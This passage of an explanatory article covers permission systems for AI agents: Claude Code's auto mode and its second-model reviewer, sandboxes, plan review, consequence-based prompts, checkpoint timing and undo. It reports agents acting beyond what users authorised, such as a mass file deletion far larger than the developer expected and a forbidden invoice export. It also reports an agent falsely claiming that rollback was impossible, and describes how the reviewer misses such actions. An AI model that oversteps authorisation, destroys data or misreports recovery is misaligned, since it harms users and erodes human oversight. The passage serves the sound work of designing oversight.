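- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
- A second AI model judges everything else, including most commands, web access and changes outside the project.

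The second model checks whether the user authorised an action as well as whether it would help. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise Claude to delete branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server. When the second model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude asks the user.

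Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a separate set of 52 real actions in which Claude had been overeager, it let through 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only those that an employee refused or someone later flagged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action.

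Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what a user would otherwise do. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned all prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action. It says auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

Most users probably weren't checking very carefully. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so having them approve every action as well would have raised the total caught to just 89.6%. Human approval adds much more when people see few requests and have time to understand each one.

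Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

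Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A person must still decide on some actions, such as calls to tools that the user has set a rule to ask about. Anthropic continues to recommend that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Automatic review has drawbacks for users even when it works. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could not understand or control very well. They also surveyed 21 research systems. Many required little effort from users, used precisely defined rules, or enforced their rules without relying on an AI model's judgement, but none fully did all three.

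### Isolated copies and agreed plans

An agent can ask for permission less often if it works where it can do little damage. A sandbox restricts which files and network connections a program can reach, and the operating system enforces the limits whatever the agent decides. Claude Code's sandbox lets it change files in the working folder but blocks the network by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

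If every dangerous request in the earlier example still led to a prompt, an 84% cut in prompts would make one in 160 dangerous instead of one in 1,000. The user would then read for 40 minutes per dangerous prompt, down from more than four hours.

The web version of Claude Code goes further and runs each session on a separate server. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that sensitive credentials stay outside this environment and the agent can send its changes only to a branch chosen in advance. The user can then examine the finished work and make one larger decision, whether to merge it, instead of dozens of small ones. However, the user may still merge the work without reading it.

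Isolation also suits people who can't judge technical commands. Anthropic put the code for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can reach only the folders the user selects. The user can let the agent read and change files in a folder without letting it delete any. The agent can still ruin a file with a bad edit, so the user needs a copy of anything important.

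In another design, used by Magentic-UI, the agent and user agree on a plan before the agent starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude explores the project and proposes changes without editing the files. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users engage with these plans. Reviewing a plan helps users notice that the agent has misunderstood the goal, but is unlikely to reveal a dangerous step that the plan doesn't mention. Users can miss even a fault that is written down, as the Plan-Then-Execute participants did when they trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones.

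### Asking about consequences

An action can look harmless by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a standard permission prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

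The proposed alternative shows the user's original restriction, the exact action, and a sentence that connects the two, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Each claim links to a record of what the agent did, kept by separate software so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account.

They tested the design on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Four groups of 20 saw different prompts.

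| What participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it by consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the consequence summary, so a one-sentence summary may be too short to explain such cases.

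The better prompt takes about 17 seconds longer to read than the short description. At 100 prompts a day, this would add 28 minutes, and users would probably start skipping the explanation. Developers could reserve the longer prompt for actions that are hard to reverse, and let the agent act without a prompt when mistakes would be easy to undo.

### How often to confirm

A user who checks a long task only at the end may find that an early mistake has ruined everything after it, but checking every step may take as much effort as doing the task by hand. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that places checkpoints to minimise the total time, based on how long each check takes, how likely each step is to fail, and how long it takes to find an error and redo the work.

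In a simplified version, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

k = √(2c / er)

Here c is the time one check takes, e is the chance that a step fails, and r is the time to redo a step. The formula leaves out the time it takes to find the error. If a check takes 10 seconds, redoing a step takes 20 seconds, and 12.5% of steps fail, the user should check about every three steps. If 1% of steps fail, checking every ten steps is enough.

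Zhou and colleagues tested their model on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. Intermediate checks cut average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks reduced completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

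Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. Users of a more reliable agent would save less time, and could lose time if they kept checking as often. Participants also wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered simple, such as filling a shopping cart, even though agents often failed at them. An agent that stops to ask about a task that seems easy may therefore annoy its user when a check is worthwhile.

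The model accounts only for time, so it would allow a $10,000 payment between two checkpoints if the agent usually got payments right. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and other factors, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. The check has to come immediately before any action that nobody can reverse.

### Adapting prompts to the task and the user

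Users could decide better if the prompt showed how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes doing this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Gu sorts requests into 30 types and calculates how often each model wins on each. A system would then recommend a model and show the user why. It would add a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a review by another model, for types of task where people often called the answers a tie.

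Gu tested whether task types help to predict which model wins, but did not test the design on users. A win rate also measures how a model compares with others, not how often it succeeds. A model that gets 20% of a kind of task right may win most comparisons with one that gets 10% right, yet still be unfit for the work. The agent's record of completed tasks of the same kind would be more useful, provided someone has checked whether they were correct.

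An agent could instead learn what its user normally allows. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations. Their program predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. Accuracy was 94.4% for its most confident predictions and 66.9% when it had no data on the person's earlier choices.

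A program that learns from people's past choices could spare them many repetitive questions, but it also reproduces their mistakes. Participants often granted too much or too little access. If a user approves 97% of prompts without reading them, a program can predict that user's decisions with 97% accuracy by always answering yes. Developers need to test such a program against choices people made carefully before letting it replace prompts.

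### Making people think before they accept

Some designs deliberately make it harder to accept an AI system's suggestion without thinking, for example by asking people for their own answer first or making them wait before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. That research concerned decisions made with AI advice, so the benefit may not carry over to permission prompts that appear dozens of times a day.

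The most useful question for an agent to ask is probably one whose answer the software can compare with the action. Before a large deletion, the program could ask roughly how many files the user expects to lose. By contrast, a user can type "yes" or wait five seconds without considering the action. In the accident of September 2026, the developer expected the agent to delete about 7,300 files, but it deleted about 55,500. A preview that followed the same pointers would have shown the difference before the agent deleted anything.

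Permission prompts that require a written answer take effort, so developers have to save them for rare and serious decisions. If every file edit required one, users would soon learn to type whatever dismissed the prompt.

### Undo and reversibility

Undo lets the user correct some mistakes that nobody caught in advance. In the earlier example of a task that risks $1,000, if undo limited the loss to $100, the success rate that an unchecked agent needs would fall from 95.5% to 75%. Catching 80% of failures lowered the required rate only to 83.3%.

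Developers can make actions reversible, or limit their cost, in several ways:

- The agent can write a message as a draft and leave the sending to the user. This works for anything that takes effect at a definite moment, including orders, public posts and calendar invitations.
- A service can keep deleted data for a set time, as Railway now does for 48 hours. That may be too short for some data. If an agent deletes a folder at six on Friday evening and its owner misses it at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed.
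- Version history lets a user return to an earlier copy of a file. It restores only what it has recorded, and Git does not record changes until someone commits them. Claude Code's auto mode therefore looks for uncommitted work before it allows a command that could discard it.
- A spending limit can't recover money, but it caps what the agent can waste. A prepaid card with $200 on it is safer than access to a bank account that holds $20,000.

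Undo helps only if the user notices the mistake in time. Someone who never discovers that a billing program ignores refunds will not go back to an earlier version. Users also benefit from knowing in advance how to restore the data, because what the agent says about recovery may be wrong. In an accident described in lecture slides from UT Austin, an agent told its user that rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

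Some actions can't be fully undone. A sender can apologise for an email but can't make the recipient forget it. Someone who leaks a password can change it, but nobody can change a leaked medical history or be sure of retrieving every copy of a trade secret. Deleting the only copy of a file is permanent, and so is missing a legal deadline. A payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover, and cancelling a flight booked by mistake may mean paying a fee.

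Anthropic rated harm in real sessions from 0 to 10, based on how reversible it was and how far it reached. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. An agent could use a similar scale to decide when to ask permission, overwriting a scratch file without a prompt but explaining any change to a live database in full before asking to make it.

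### Does friction make users switch protection off?

The main objection to these checks is that users will disable them if they get in the way. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users give Codex full access to their computers or write overly broad rules. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any Python program it can write.

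Claude Code's users did much the same. As of June 2026, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or told Claude not to ask again about commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Anthropic's usage records also showed that auto-approval becomes more common with experience. These figures don't prove that annoyance was the cause, and some users may have been acting sensibly. Anthropic recommends the bypass mode for isolated containers and virtual machines, where an agent can do less damage, but its figures don't show how many bypass-mode sessions ran in one.

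A stricter check can catch fewer dangerous actions overall if more users turn it off. Suppose everyone's agents are equally likely to do something dangerous. A prompt that catches 75% of dangerous actions, but that a quarter of users turn off, catches about 56% overall. A less intrusive check that catches 60%, and that only 5% of users turn off, catches 57%. The people who turn off protection may also give their agents the most freedom, and then the stricter check would do worse than this comparison suggests.

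OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in giving agents more freedom, but their figures are still a good reason not to ask users about every action. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The automatic reviewer refused seven of the 720, and Codex found another way to continue after four of those refusals, leaving three for a person to decide. At 15 seconds each, a person would need three hours to answer all 720 prompts and 45 seconds to answer three.

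The objection is much weaker against protections that don't interrupt the user. Separate backups, version history and delayed deletion work in the background, so users have little reason to turn them off. Sandboxes fall in between. They remove many prompts, but Anthropic concedes that they take a lot of upkeep, because users have to configure each new capability and some tasks need access that the sandbox forbids. To keep users from turning a sandbox off, developers have to make it easy to allow one more folder or website without allowing everything.
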